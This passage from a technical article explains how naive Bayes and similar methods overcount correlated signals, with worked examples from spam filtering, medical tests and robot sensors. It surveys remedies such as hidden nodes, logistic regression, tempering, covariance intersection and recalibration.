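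Domingos and Pazzani also examine a case where the exaggeration is uneven. Signal B is an exact copy of signal A, while signal C is independent of both, and the two classes are equally common. Let a be the probability of spam given A alone, and c the probability given C alone. The best rule and the naive rule are

best: choose spam if c > 1 − a

naive: choose spam if c > (1 − a)² / (a² + (1 − a)²)

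Naive Bayes and the correct rule disagree only when A and C point in opposite directions and C is slightly stronger. If a is 60% and c is 35%, the correct probability of spam is 45%, but naive Bayes gives 55%. The two rules disagree for just under 10% of all combinations of a and c. With more copies of A, that share rises toward 25%, because the classifier eventually follows A and is wrong whenever C disagrees and is stronger.

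### When weak signals outvote a strong one

Suppose that half of all messages are spam, and that 40% of spam and 20% of legitimate messages end with the same advertising footer. Suppose also that 2% of spam and 40% of legitimate messages come from an address in the recipient's contacts, and that the two features are independent within each group. Among 1,000 spam and 1,000 legitimate messages, 8 spam and 80 legitimate ones have both features, so a message with both has about a 9% chance of being spam.

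Each word of the footer has a likelihood ratio of 2, and the known sender has a ratio of 1/20. The table shows the naive estimate if the footer's words appear nowhere else.

| Words in the footer | Naive probability of spam | Actual probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 3 | 29% | 9% |
| 4 | 44% | 9% |
| 5 | 62% | 9% |
| 8 | 93% | 9% |

With five words, the copies of one weak signal together outweigh the strong one and reverse the decision. Moving the threshold cannot fix this. Suppose another message contains a single telling word with a ratio of 1.5, so its naive and actual probabilities are both 60%. The filter rates the message from the known sender as more suspicious than this one, so any threshold that stops this message also stops the one from the known sender. The scoring of travelers' payments failed in the same way, by ranking three alerts above two.

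*Induction of Selective Bayesian Classifiers* (Langley and Sage 2013, originally from 1994) gives an even smaller example. A case belongs to a class if at least two of three features are present. Naive Bayes learns this rule perfectly because it gives each feature an equal vote. If the data contain a copy of the first feature, that feature gets two votes. A case with only the first feature and a case with only the other two then both end in a tie, so whichever class the program assigns to ties, it gets one of the eight possible cases wrong.

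### What the early comparisons found

Researchers had studied this problem in medical software before spam filters existed. In *An Empirical Comparison of Three Inference Methods*, a 1988 study, Heckerman (2013) tested ways of combining evidence in Pathfinder, a program that helped pathologists diagnose 51 diseases from lymph-node tissue. The developers had already merged obviously dependent features, such as the size and distribution of dead tissue. A trainee pathologist recorded what was visible in 26 biopsies. Heckerman dropped two because the expert found the recorded findings confusing and two of the methods had ruled out every disease.

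The expert who had supplied Pathfinder's probabilities rated how well the results of three methods matched his own beliefs. Naive Bayes, which assumes independence given each disease, scored 8.5 out of 10. The older scheme that Johnson criticized, which assumes independence given the absence of each disease as well, scored 7.3. The third method, which drew on Dempster–Shafer theory, scored almost zero.

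In 5 of the 24 cases, however, the expert preferred the older scheme to naive Bayes. Heckerman attributed this to naive Bayes overcounting subtle dependencies that remained in the data, which concentrated its probabilities too heavily on a few diseases. The older scheme overcounted too, but its extra assumption blurred the differences between diseases and partly hid the error.

These differences did not affect the diagnoses. Heckerman measured the harm of each misdiagnosis as the risk of immediate death that the expert would accept to avoid it. Naive Bayes and the older scheme each chose the best diagnosis in 17 of the 24 cases, and their mistakes did the same harm, equivalent to a risk of about 0.08% per patient. In 20 cases, naive Bayes put 95% of the probability on diseases with the same treatment and outlook, so an exaggerated preference among them was harmless. The evidence is limited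 to one field and one expert, whose judgment also set the standard for a correct diagnosis.

In *Reasoning under Uncertainty*, Lehner and Sadigh (2013, originally 1991) simulated the effects of ignoring dependence. They drew the probability of a hypothesis at random, then the probability of each signal given the hypothesis and all earlier signals. They compared the exact calculation with naive Bayes across many such random distributions. The table gives the average results when the hypothesis was true. The last column measures the gap between a method's probabilities when the hypothesis was true and when it was false, relative to their spread.

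| Method | Signals | Probability above 89% | Probability below 11% | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 4 | 46.7% | 6.8% | 1.00 |
| Exact | 7 | 65.0% | 4.7% | 1.61 |
| Naive Bayes | 4 | 32.1% | 9.1% | 0.60 |
| Naive Bayes | 7 | 35.6% | 9.0% | 0.68 |

Three extra signals improved the exact calculation a great deal but naive Bayes hardly at all. This test is harsher than email filtering, because in these random worlds a signal can support the hypothesis when another signal is present and oppose it when the other is absent, which most words in an email do not do.

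Langley and Sage tried leaving out redundant features. Their program started with no features and added them one at a time, as long as accuracy on the training data did not fall. They tested it on six data sets, three where naive Bayes had beaten a decision tree and three where it had lost. A decision tree classifies cases through a series of questions and can take dependence into account. Leaving out features clearly improved accuracy on the three sets where naive Bayes had lost, although the tree remained ahead on two of them. It did no harm on the other three sets.

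Domingos and Pazzani ran a larger comparison on 28 data sets. Naive Bayes was more accurate than a decision tree on 19 of them and less accurate on 9, with average accuracies of 79.1% and 77.2%. They also measured how dependent each pair of features was within each class, and found that this dependence explained only 4% of the variation in the accuracy gap between the two methods. Naive Bayes reached 91% accuracy against the tree's 78% on a data set about labor contracts, which had some of the strongest dependence, but 88% against 99% on chess endgames, which had some of the weakest.

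Average dependence between pairs is a crude measure because it does not show whether the dependence affects decisions. Correcting the strongest dependence may not help much. On an artificial problem, naive Bayes was right 92.8% of the time. Merging the two most dependent features into one lowered its accuracy to 90.1%, while merging the two least dependent raised it to 96.9%.

Naive Bayes can also do well when data is scarce, because it has few numbers to estimate and chance patterns in a small sample affect it less. In simulations with 16 to 64 features and up to about 1,000 training cases, it was more accurate than decision rules derived from trees. With more data, the rules approached perfect accuracy, while naive Bayes still got about a third of cases wrong.

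Peot's *Geometric Implications of the Naive Bayes Assumption* (2013, first published in 1996) gives a reason for that limit. For two classes, naive Bayes adds up one weight per signal and compares the total with a threshold. With two yes-or-no signals, this rule can reproduce 14 of the 16 possible ways to assign the signal combinations to classes. The exceptions are "the signals match" and its opposite, as with the two coins discussed earlier. With four signals, it can reproduce fewer than 3%. Peot conjectured that naive Bayes would therefore get worse as signals are added, unless there was good reason to expect independence. But real problems are not a random sample of all possible assignments. In Domingos and Pazzani's simulations, the advantage of naive Bayes on small samples grew with the number of signals.

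### Accuracy and calibration in recent tests

*Federated Learning with Discriminative Naive Bayes Classifier* (2025) still describes the accuracy of naive Bayes as often competitive, but a large recent comparison is less favorable. *Hierarchical Empirical-Bayes Naive Bayes* (Nguyen, Truong and colleagues, 2026) used 31 data sets with up to 20,000 cases each to compare two methods. One was naive Bayes with improved estimates for rare values. The other averages many models, each of which lets every feature depend on one chosen feature as well as on the class. Allowing this dependence gave higher accuracy on 28 of the 31 sets. On seven of them, the averaging method had an average accuracy of 88%, compared with 84% for ordinary naive Bayes.

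Ordinary naive Bayes was overconfident on all three data sets tested for calibration. Calibration error here is the average gap between the stated probability of the chosen class and how often that class was correct.

| Data set | Ordinary naive Bayes | Better estimates for rare values | Better estimates and weighted features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon employees | 6.0 points | 4.1 points | 1.9 points |
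| Advertising clicks | 10.8 points | 6.8 points | 3.2 points |
| Nomao | 11.9 points | 11.9 points | 7.1 points |

The first two sets have features with thousands of possible values, and better estimates removed about a third of the gap. Overconfidence can therefore come from scarce data as well as from dependence. On Nomao, which has 118 features with fewer values each, better estimates made no difference, but weighting helped. Weighting multiplied the evidence from each feature by a number that is never above 1 for a yes-or-no question, so it shrank the total. This is what we would expect if overlapping features caused much of the error, although the study did not test that directly.

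### Which uses tolerate the error

Overcounting does little harm to a ranking when it exaggerates the evidence by a similar amount in every case, as it may have done for the insurance claims. It distorts the ranking when some cases contain many copies of one signal and others contain none.

A fixed threshold also works if someone tunes it on cases whose correct classification is known. Domingos and Pazzani show this with a class of cases that have at least 8 of 25 features. Naive Bayes wrongly accepts cases with 6 or 7 of them. Adding a constant to the score, which is the same as moving the threshold, removed all such errors in the versions of this problem they tested, which had up to 17 features. On a mushroom data set, a constant tuned on the training data raised accuracy from 93.9% to 96.2%. The threshold may need retuning if the mix of cases changes.

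Acting on the probability itself is riskier. If losing a legitimate message is 999 times as bad as receiving spam, a filter should discard only messages with a spam probability above 99.9%. But with ten signals whose correlation is 0.3 and a prior of 50%, a score of 99.9% calculated by assuming independence corresponds to a true probability of only 87%. A filter that discards at that score acts as if losing a legitimate message were only about 6.5 times as bad, so it discards messages the user would want to keep. Some developers therefore recalibrate the scores afterwards, as *Interpretable and Calibrated Classification of Clinical Data Using Supervised Feature Binarization* (2026) does for clinical data.

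The error also spreads if another program uses the score as its prior. In the phrase example, the filter gives 98.8% where the true probability is 75%. Suppose a second program checks the sender's identity and correctly updates on a sign that is nine times as common in legitimate mail as in spam, independently of the words. Starting from 75%, the probability of spam falls to 25%, and the message should go through. Starting from 98.8%, it falls only to 90%.

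## What can be done when signals are correlated?

The filter that gave one phrase a 98.8% probability of being spam had counted that phrase four times. The simplest remedy is to trace each signal to its origin and count each origin once. This requires no probabilities, only a record of where the signals came from. With such a record, an analyst would have counted Curveball as one source instead of a hundred.

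Keeping only one of several correlated signals discards information when the signals share only part of their origin. Ten signals with a correlation of 0.3 carry as much information as 2.7 independent ones, so an observer who keeps one discards almost two thirds of the evidence. Gustafsson and Hendeby, in lecture slides on combining estimates, call it "very conservative" to keep the better of two estimates and ignore the other.

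An observer who keeps only the strongest signal also has to choose it by its known accuracy, before seeing the results. Suppose a doctor runs the clinic's two independent tests and counts a single positive if either test is positive. This rule gives a positive for 99% of ill patients and 19% of healthy ones, so a positive multiplies the odds of illness by 5.2, rather than by the 9 for a positive on one test chosen in advance.

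### Measuring the second signal after the first

The chain rule requires the second signal's likelihood ratio among cases with the same first result, and researchers can sometimes measure it. In Fanshawe and colleagues' bowel-cancer data, 9 patients with cancer and 129 without had a positive first stool test. The repeat test was positive for 8 of the 9 and 63 of the 129, so its likelihood ratio is 0.89/0.49, or about 1.8, whereas independence would imply about 9.

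Such a study is fairly cheap because only people with a positive first test have to take the second, but its figures apply only when the tests are given in that order and the first is positive. Each yes-or-no signal doubles the number of possible sequences of earlier results, so the tenth signal would need separate figures for 512 sequences.

Studies of single tests don't show how often each combination of results occurs, so Fanshawe and colleagues ask researchers to publish tables of these frequencies. They also describe two analyses by Novielli and colleagues that pooled studies of a blood test called D-dimer and a clinical checklist called the Wells score. The strength of the dependence between the test and the checklist affected the conclusions about cost-effectiveness.

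### Modeling the shared cause

If researchers know what the signals have in common, they can add it to the model as a variable, called a hidden node. The signals depend on the node, which depends on the latent state.

*ANCHOR* (Qiu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses hidden nodes to estimate probabilities with a language model. The model lists factors that bear on a question, such as whether noodles cook more efficiently in hot water than in warm water. For that question it lists both "energy efficiency" and "energy and time efficiency", which naive Bayes would count as two pieces of evidence. The language model then sorts the factors into groups and gives each group a hidden node.

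Let β be the probability that the node is "on" if the hypothesis is true. Factor a appears with probability θₐ if the node is on and 1 − θₐ if it is off, and likewise for factor b. The covariance of the two factors, given the hypothesis, is then

covariance = β × (1 − β) × (2θₐ − 1) × (2θ_b − 1)

This applies the earlier formula for the correlation that a common cause produces within one hypothesis. The covariance is positive whenever both factors have the same sign and the node's state is uncertain.

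Suppose the node is on with probability 80% if the hypothesis is true and 20% if it is false, and θ is 90% for every factor. Each factor then has a likelihood ratio of 0.74/0.26, or 2.85. For three factors under the same node,

P(all three | true) = 0.8 × 0.9³ + 0.2 × 0.1³ = 0.583

P(all three | false) = 0.2 × 0.9³ + 0.8 × 0.1³ = 0.147

Together, the factors under this node multiply the odds by 4.0, while naive Bayes would multiply them by 23. Adding more factors under the node cannot raise the ratio above 0.8/0.2 = 4, the ratio from observing the node directly. Factors under different nodes multiply as usual, so two such groups give a ratio of 16.

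Qiu and colleagues tested the method on everyday questions. Given two conditions that both support an outcome, the program had to decide which supports it more strongly, or whether both support it equally. The table gives F1 scores, which account for both missed and wrong answers on a scale from 0 to 1 (best). Random guessing scores 0.333.

| Method | Smaller language model (Qwen2.5-32B) | Larger language model (Qwen2.5-72B) |
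|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes alone | 0.558 | 0.506 |
| Hidden nodes alone | 0.479 | 0.557 |
| Weighted average of both | 0.572 | 0.596 |

Hidden nodes helped the larger model and hurt the smaller one, perhaps because the smaller one sorted the factors badly. Averaging gave the best results, with a 20% weight on hidden nodes for the smaller model and 50% for the larger.

However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of dependence, because the two methods use the language model's estimates differently. The model estimates how strongly each factor supports the outcome. Naive Bayes applies that estimate to the link between factor and outcome, but the network applies it to the link between factor and node. In the example above, a factor rated at 90% therefore has a likelihood ratio of 9 in naive Bayes but only 2.85 in the network, even if no other factor overlaps with it. The scores also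 measure whether the program ranks conditions correctly, not whether its probabilities are calibrated.

*Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* accounts for only some of the correlation between its signals. The model estimates the probability that a system, such as a chicken or a chatbot, is conscious. It uses 206 indicators, most of which bear on consciousness through 70 "subfeatures" and 20 broader features. The paper calls conditional independence unrealistic but assumes it to keep the calculation manageable, since modelling correlated variables would require many more numbers. Overlapping indicators usually share a parent subfeature, which limits the double-counting. If the presence of a subfeature multiplies the odds of its feature by 6.7, for instance, no number of indicators under that subfeature can multiply those odds by more than 6.7.

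The limit doesn't help when overlapping indicators belong to different subfeatures. It also doesn't apply across features, which the model treats as independent given whether the system is conscious. According to some theories of consciousness, certain features matter only in combination, and the model cannot represent that.

Models with hidden nodes can also have more unknown numbers than the data can determine. Fanshawe and colleagues reanalyzed the bowel-cancer data with a model in which hospital records could miss some cancers. To make the model workable, they assumed that both stool tests were equally accurate, that the records never reported a false cancer, and that errors in the records were independent of errors in the tests. They also had to supply prior estimates. The estimated correlation between the two tests was 0.48 among healthy patients, with a range of 0.40 to 0.56. Among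 patients with cancer it was 0.56, but the data barely constrained it, with a range of 0.07 to 0.93.

### Fitting all the signals together

Researchers who know the true state of many cases can skip the separate likelihood ratios and estimate the joint effect of the signals directly. Logistic regression does this by giving each signal a weight:

log-odds = a + b₁ × signal₁ + b₂ × signal₂ + …

The formula looks like naive Bayes, but fitting it to the outcomes sets all the weights at once. Two signals that carry the same information therefore split the weight that one of them would get alone.

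When each stool test is analyzed alone, the odds of cancer are 82 times as high after a positive first test as after a negative one, and 43 times as high for the second test. A logistic regression that fits both tests together to the same counts lowers these factors to about 27 and 6.6. It gives patients with two positives an 11% probability of cancer, which matches the observed 8 in 71. With only ten cancers in the data, the regression weights are very uncertain, but their sum is far closer to the truth than the sum of the weights from the separate analyses.

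Fanshawe and colleagues point out that regression in its usual form requires every test result for every participant. It therefore can't combine one hospital's study of a blood test with another's study of a scan, and being able to do so was a large part of the appeal of assuming conditional independence. The constant a also depends on the share of ill people in the study, so a clinic with a different share has to adjust it.

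A regression with one weight per signal cannot represent every kind of dependence. In the fraud example, the effect of a third alert depends on whether the other two are present. The regression needs extra terms for combinations of signals to capture this, and thirty signals have 435 pairs. Prenatal screening avoids this problem by assuming bell-shaped distributions, for which one correlation per pair of signals in each group is enough to describe the dependence.

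### Adding a sensor's bias to the state

In a Bayes filter, the shared cause is often a slowly changing sensor fault. Suppose a robot measures its distance from a wall. Each reading has random noise of about 2 cm, and the sensor has a constant bias of about 2 cm in an unknown direction. After 100 readings, a filter that ignores the bias calculates an uncertainty of 0.2 cm, but the typical error is still about 2 cm.

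The remedy is to include both distance and bias in the state, just as the state of the noisy communication line included both the bit and the regime. Given both, the readings are independent again. The filter then gives the correct uncertainty, about 2 cm, but the distance estimate is no more precise because readings from one sensor cannot separate the distance from the bias.

To learn the bias, the robot needs a reference, such as a wall whose distance it already knows. Taking 25 readings of that wall reduces its uncertainty about the bias from 2 cm to 0.4 cm, which makes later measurements of other walls more accurate. The prediction step also has to account for drift in the bias. If the bias typically shifts by 0.1 cm every second, in random directions, the uncertainty returns to 2 cm after about seven minutes, and the robot has to recalibrate.

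This remedy requires a realistic estimate of how fast the bias changes. If the filter's drift rate is set too low, it will rely on an old calibration for too long.

### Discounting the evidence

Sometimes an observer knows that signals overlap but can't describe how. A crude remedy is to raise the likelihoods to a power α between 0 and 1, which statisticians call tempering:

posterior odds = prior odds × (product of the likelihood ratios)^α

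For equally correlated normal signals, the right power is 1/(1 + (n − 1)r), the correction factor given earlier. For ten signals with a correlation of 0.3, the power is about 0.27.

A robot that finds its position with a laser range finder measures distances in many directions, and the standard model multiplies the probabilities of all the beams as if they were independent given the robot's position and the map. Slides from a robotics course at Cornell University (2026) list people and map errors as violations of this assumption. A person standing near the robot, for example, shortens a whole group of neighboring beams. The slides also note that the assumption makes the computation much more tractable. Slides from the University of Washington (2026) sum up the model as "Overconfident!", and another set from the same university says that overconfidence in a measurement "can be catastrophic".

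Suppose a robot is working out its position from 180 sensor beams, and each beam's reading is 1.1 times as probable at one spot as at another. Multiplying the probabilities as if the beams were independent favors the first spot by 28 million to 1, and a robot that confident may never recover if it is wrong. Raising each probability to the power 0.1 before multiplying reduces the ratio to 5.6 to 1.

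Laser beams can be dependent even when nobody is in the way. *A Rigorously Bayesian Beam Model and an Adaptive Full Scan Model* (2014) describes an experiment in a rectangular room with an industrial robot in the middle. A laser scanner took 1,500 measurements from random positions within a small area. The readings of a single beam clustered around more than one distance, as would happen if a small shift in the scanner's position determined whether the beam hit the robot or the wall behind it, and the same shift affects neighboring beams together.

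*A Rigorously Bayesian Beam Model and an Adaptive Full Scan Model* instead uses a simplified map to simulate 150 complete scans from positions in that area, then estimates the probability of a whole scan from them. This matched the multiple clusters, which a bell-shaped model could not. The method is a form of the hidden-node remedy, with the exact position as the hidden node. It needs a map and more computation than raising the likelihood to a fixed power.

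Choosing the power is difficult. *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering* (2026) describes practical advice on this as an open question. It also finds a threshold at about 1/√n for n observations, below which the posterior average no longer has its usual bell-shaped distribution in large samples. Roughly, the data then count for so little that the prior shifts the average by as much as the sampling error. Correlated signals can easily require a power below this threshold. For 1,000 signals with a correlation of 0.1, the right power is 0.01, while the threshold is about 0.03.

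*Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian inference* (2025) describes one straightforward method, which is to pick the power that performs best on held-back data. But it also cites a proof that, as the sample grows, the predictions approach the same limit for a wide range of powers. With a lot of data, this method may therefore not help much in finding the right power.

A single power discounts independent signals as well as overlapping ones. In the spam example, a five-word footer multiplied the odds by 32 and a known sender divided them by 20, leaving 1.6 to 1 in favor of spam. Any positive power of 1.6 is still above 1, so the tempered odds still favor spam. Applying a power of 0.2 to the footer alone gives the correct 9% probability of spam, but that requires knowing which signals overlap.

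### Combining estimates with an unknown overlap

Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann introduced covariance intersection in 1997 for cases where nobody knows how far two estimates overlap. It applies to estimates of quantities, such as the position of a vehicle, that come with a statement of their own uncertainty. Let x₁ and x₂ be the estimates, and P₁ and P₂ their covariance matrices, which give the size and direction of their typical errors. The combined estimate x and its covariance P are

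P⁻¹ = ω × P₁⁻¹ + (1 − ω) × P₂⁻¹

x = P × [ω × P₁⁻¹ × x₁ + (1 − ω) × P₂⁻¹ × x₂]

The user chooses the weight ω, between 0 and 1, to make P as small as possible. The correct formula for independent estimates is the same, except that both weights are 1. Because the weights in covariance intersection add up to 1, information that both estimates contain counts only once.

*A Quarter Century of Covariance Intersection* (Forsling, Noack and Hendeby, 2024) gives a short proof that covariance intersection never understates the uncertainty of the combined estimate. The method is equivalent to inflating the two estimates' covariances from P₁ and P₂ to P₁/ω and P₂/(1 − ω), then combining the estimates as if they were uncorrelated. This inflation is always large enough to cover any correlation the two could have. The proof assumes that P₁ and P₂ don't understate the errors, so the method doesn't correct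 estimates that are already overconfident.

Suppose sensor A measures a car's east-west position accurately but its north-south position poorly, and sensor B does the opposite. The table gives variances in square meters.

| Estimate | East–west | North–south | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| B alone | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Covariance intersection (ω = ½) | 1.8 | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| Formula for independent estimates | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 |

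Covariance intersection reduces the total variance from 10 to 3.6 without any knowledge of the overlap. If the sensors are independent, the correct total is 1.8, half the stated figure. Both formulas give the same estimated position here, but the overstated variance causes a filter to give too much weight to the next noisy measurement.

The right weights depend on the estimates being combined. In an example from Forsling and colleagues, one estimate has variances of 1 and 1, and the other has variances of 10 and 0.5. Equal weights give a total variance of about 2.5, which is worse than the 2 of the first estimate alone. The best weight on the first estimate, about 0.97, brings the total only slightly below 2.

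For a single quantity, the method does no better than the more precise estimate. If two estimates have variances of 1 and 4, the best ω is 1, and the method returns the first estimate unchanged. If the estimates were independent, combining them would give a variance of 0.8. A doctor with two overlapping estimates of the log-odds of a disease would therefore gain nothing from the method over keeping the more precise one.

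Forsling and colleagues also simulated a car and a truck that tracked a van and exchanged their estimates. The trackers' errors became correlated even before any exchange, because both failed to predict the same movements of the van. When the car combined the estimates as if they were independent, its estimate of the van's path became overconfident, and it gave new measurements too little weight and overshot when the van turned. These problems did not occur when the car used covariance intersection. This was one simulated run, though they describe the result as typical.

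Reinhardt, Noack and colleagues, in *Minimum Covariance Bounds for the Fusion under Unknown Correlations*, prove that covariance intersection is optimal for two estimates whose correlation is completely unknown, but not necessarily for three or more. Users often know something about the correlation, in which case the method may be too cautious. Noack, Sijs and Hanebeck discuss a less cautious alternative in *Inverse Covariance Intersection*. For two estimates, any tighter bound has to assume in advance that some correlations are impossible.

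### Allowing for a fault in the whole set

These methods all deal with suspected overlap. To account for a hidden error, such as the contamination of the Roman pot, an analyst can include it as a hypothesis with a small probability.

Suppose the clinic's laboratory swaps 1 blood sample in 200 with that of a random patient, and then runs many independent tests on the sample. If all of them are positive, the blood almost certainly comes from an ill person, but not necessarily from this patient. The likelihood ratio cannot exceed about 2,000, however many tests the laboratory runs. If the prior probability of illness is 10%, the chance that the patient is healthy therefore cannot fall below 0.45%. Without the possibility of a swap, five positives would reduce that chance to 0.015%. Testing a second blood sample would reduce it much further than running more tests on the first.

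The limit depends on how often laboratories swap samples, which they seldom know exactly. If they swap 1 sample in 1,000, the chance that the patient is healthy can fall to 0.09%, and if they swap 1 in 50, it stays above 1.8%. Even a rough estimate is much better than leaving the fault out, which amounts to assuming a rate of zero. The observer also has to specify what the signals look like when the fault is present, and can't do so for a fault that nobody has thought of.

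### Recalibrating the final score

Developers can also leave the naive calculation alone and correct its result. They collect past cases with known outcomes and fit a curve from the naive score to the actual frequency, for example

corrected log-odds = a + b × naive log-odds

For ten equally correlated signals with r = 0.3 and a prior of 50%, the fit would give a = 0 and b = 0.27, the same discount as in tempering. But the fit estimates the discount from outcomes, so nobody has to guess it.

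Recalibration gives all cases with the same naive score the same corrected probability, even if their true probabilities differ. The message from a known sender with the five-word footer has a naive score of 62% but a true probability of 9%. Suppose messages like it are as common as another type whose naive score of 62% is correct. After recalibration, both types receive about 35%. That figure is calibrated, since about 35% of these messages are spam, but it is wrong for each type.

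The past cases also have to resemble future ones, and the payments a bank chose to investigate may not resemble future payments. Verifying extreme scores takes a lot of data. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 1,000 discarded messages are legitimate, a developer would have to check about 3,000 of them and find no legitimate ones.

### Choosing a source that fails differently

The remedies so far make better use of signals the observer already has, but choosing the next signal well sometimes helps more. If ten signals have a pairwise correlation of 0.3, adding an eleventh of the same kind raises the effective number of independent signals from 2.70 to 2.75. Adding an equally strong signal with independent errors raises it to 3.70, about twenty times the gain. Even an independent signal a tenth as strong adds about twice as much as the eleventh correlated one.

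For quantities with several dimensions, the best sensor to add is one whose errors are largest in a different direction. In the car example, combining A with B by covariance intersection cut the total variance from 10 to 3.6. If both sensors had been poor from north to south, with identical covariances, the total would have stayed at 10. Forsling and colleagues find the method weakest in cases like this.

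The observer needs to know which sources share errors, and measuring this, as was done for the rapid HIV tests, is a better guide than comparing brand names. Changing how a panel votes doesn't replace that knowledge, since different voting rules helped little with the correlated AI judges. A source with different errors can still be too inaccurate to help, so its likelihood ratio also matters.

### Matching the remedy to what is known

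| What the observer knows | Remedy | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Where each signal came from | Count each origin once | Discards what each signal adds on its own |
| How the second signal behaves after each first result | Use that likelihood ratio | Needs separate figures for every history |
| What the signals share, and how strongly it affects them | Add a hidden node | Data may not determine all the numbers |
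| All signals and the true state for many cases | Fit a logistic regression | Misses combinations unless the model includes them |
| That a sensor has a slowly changing bias | Add the bias to the state | Can't learn the bias without a reference |
| Roughly how much the signals overlap | Raise the likelihoods to a power below 1 | Weakens independent signals too |
| The uncertainty of each estimate, but not the overlap | Covariance intersection | Can double the stated variance if the estimates are independent |
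| That one fault could affect every signal | Add the fault as a hypothesis | Depends on a rough guess of its probability |
| Past scores and their outcomes | Recalibrate the final score | Can't separate different cases with the same score |
| Which sources share errors | Choose the next signal from one that doesn't | May cost more or be less accurate |
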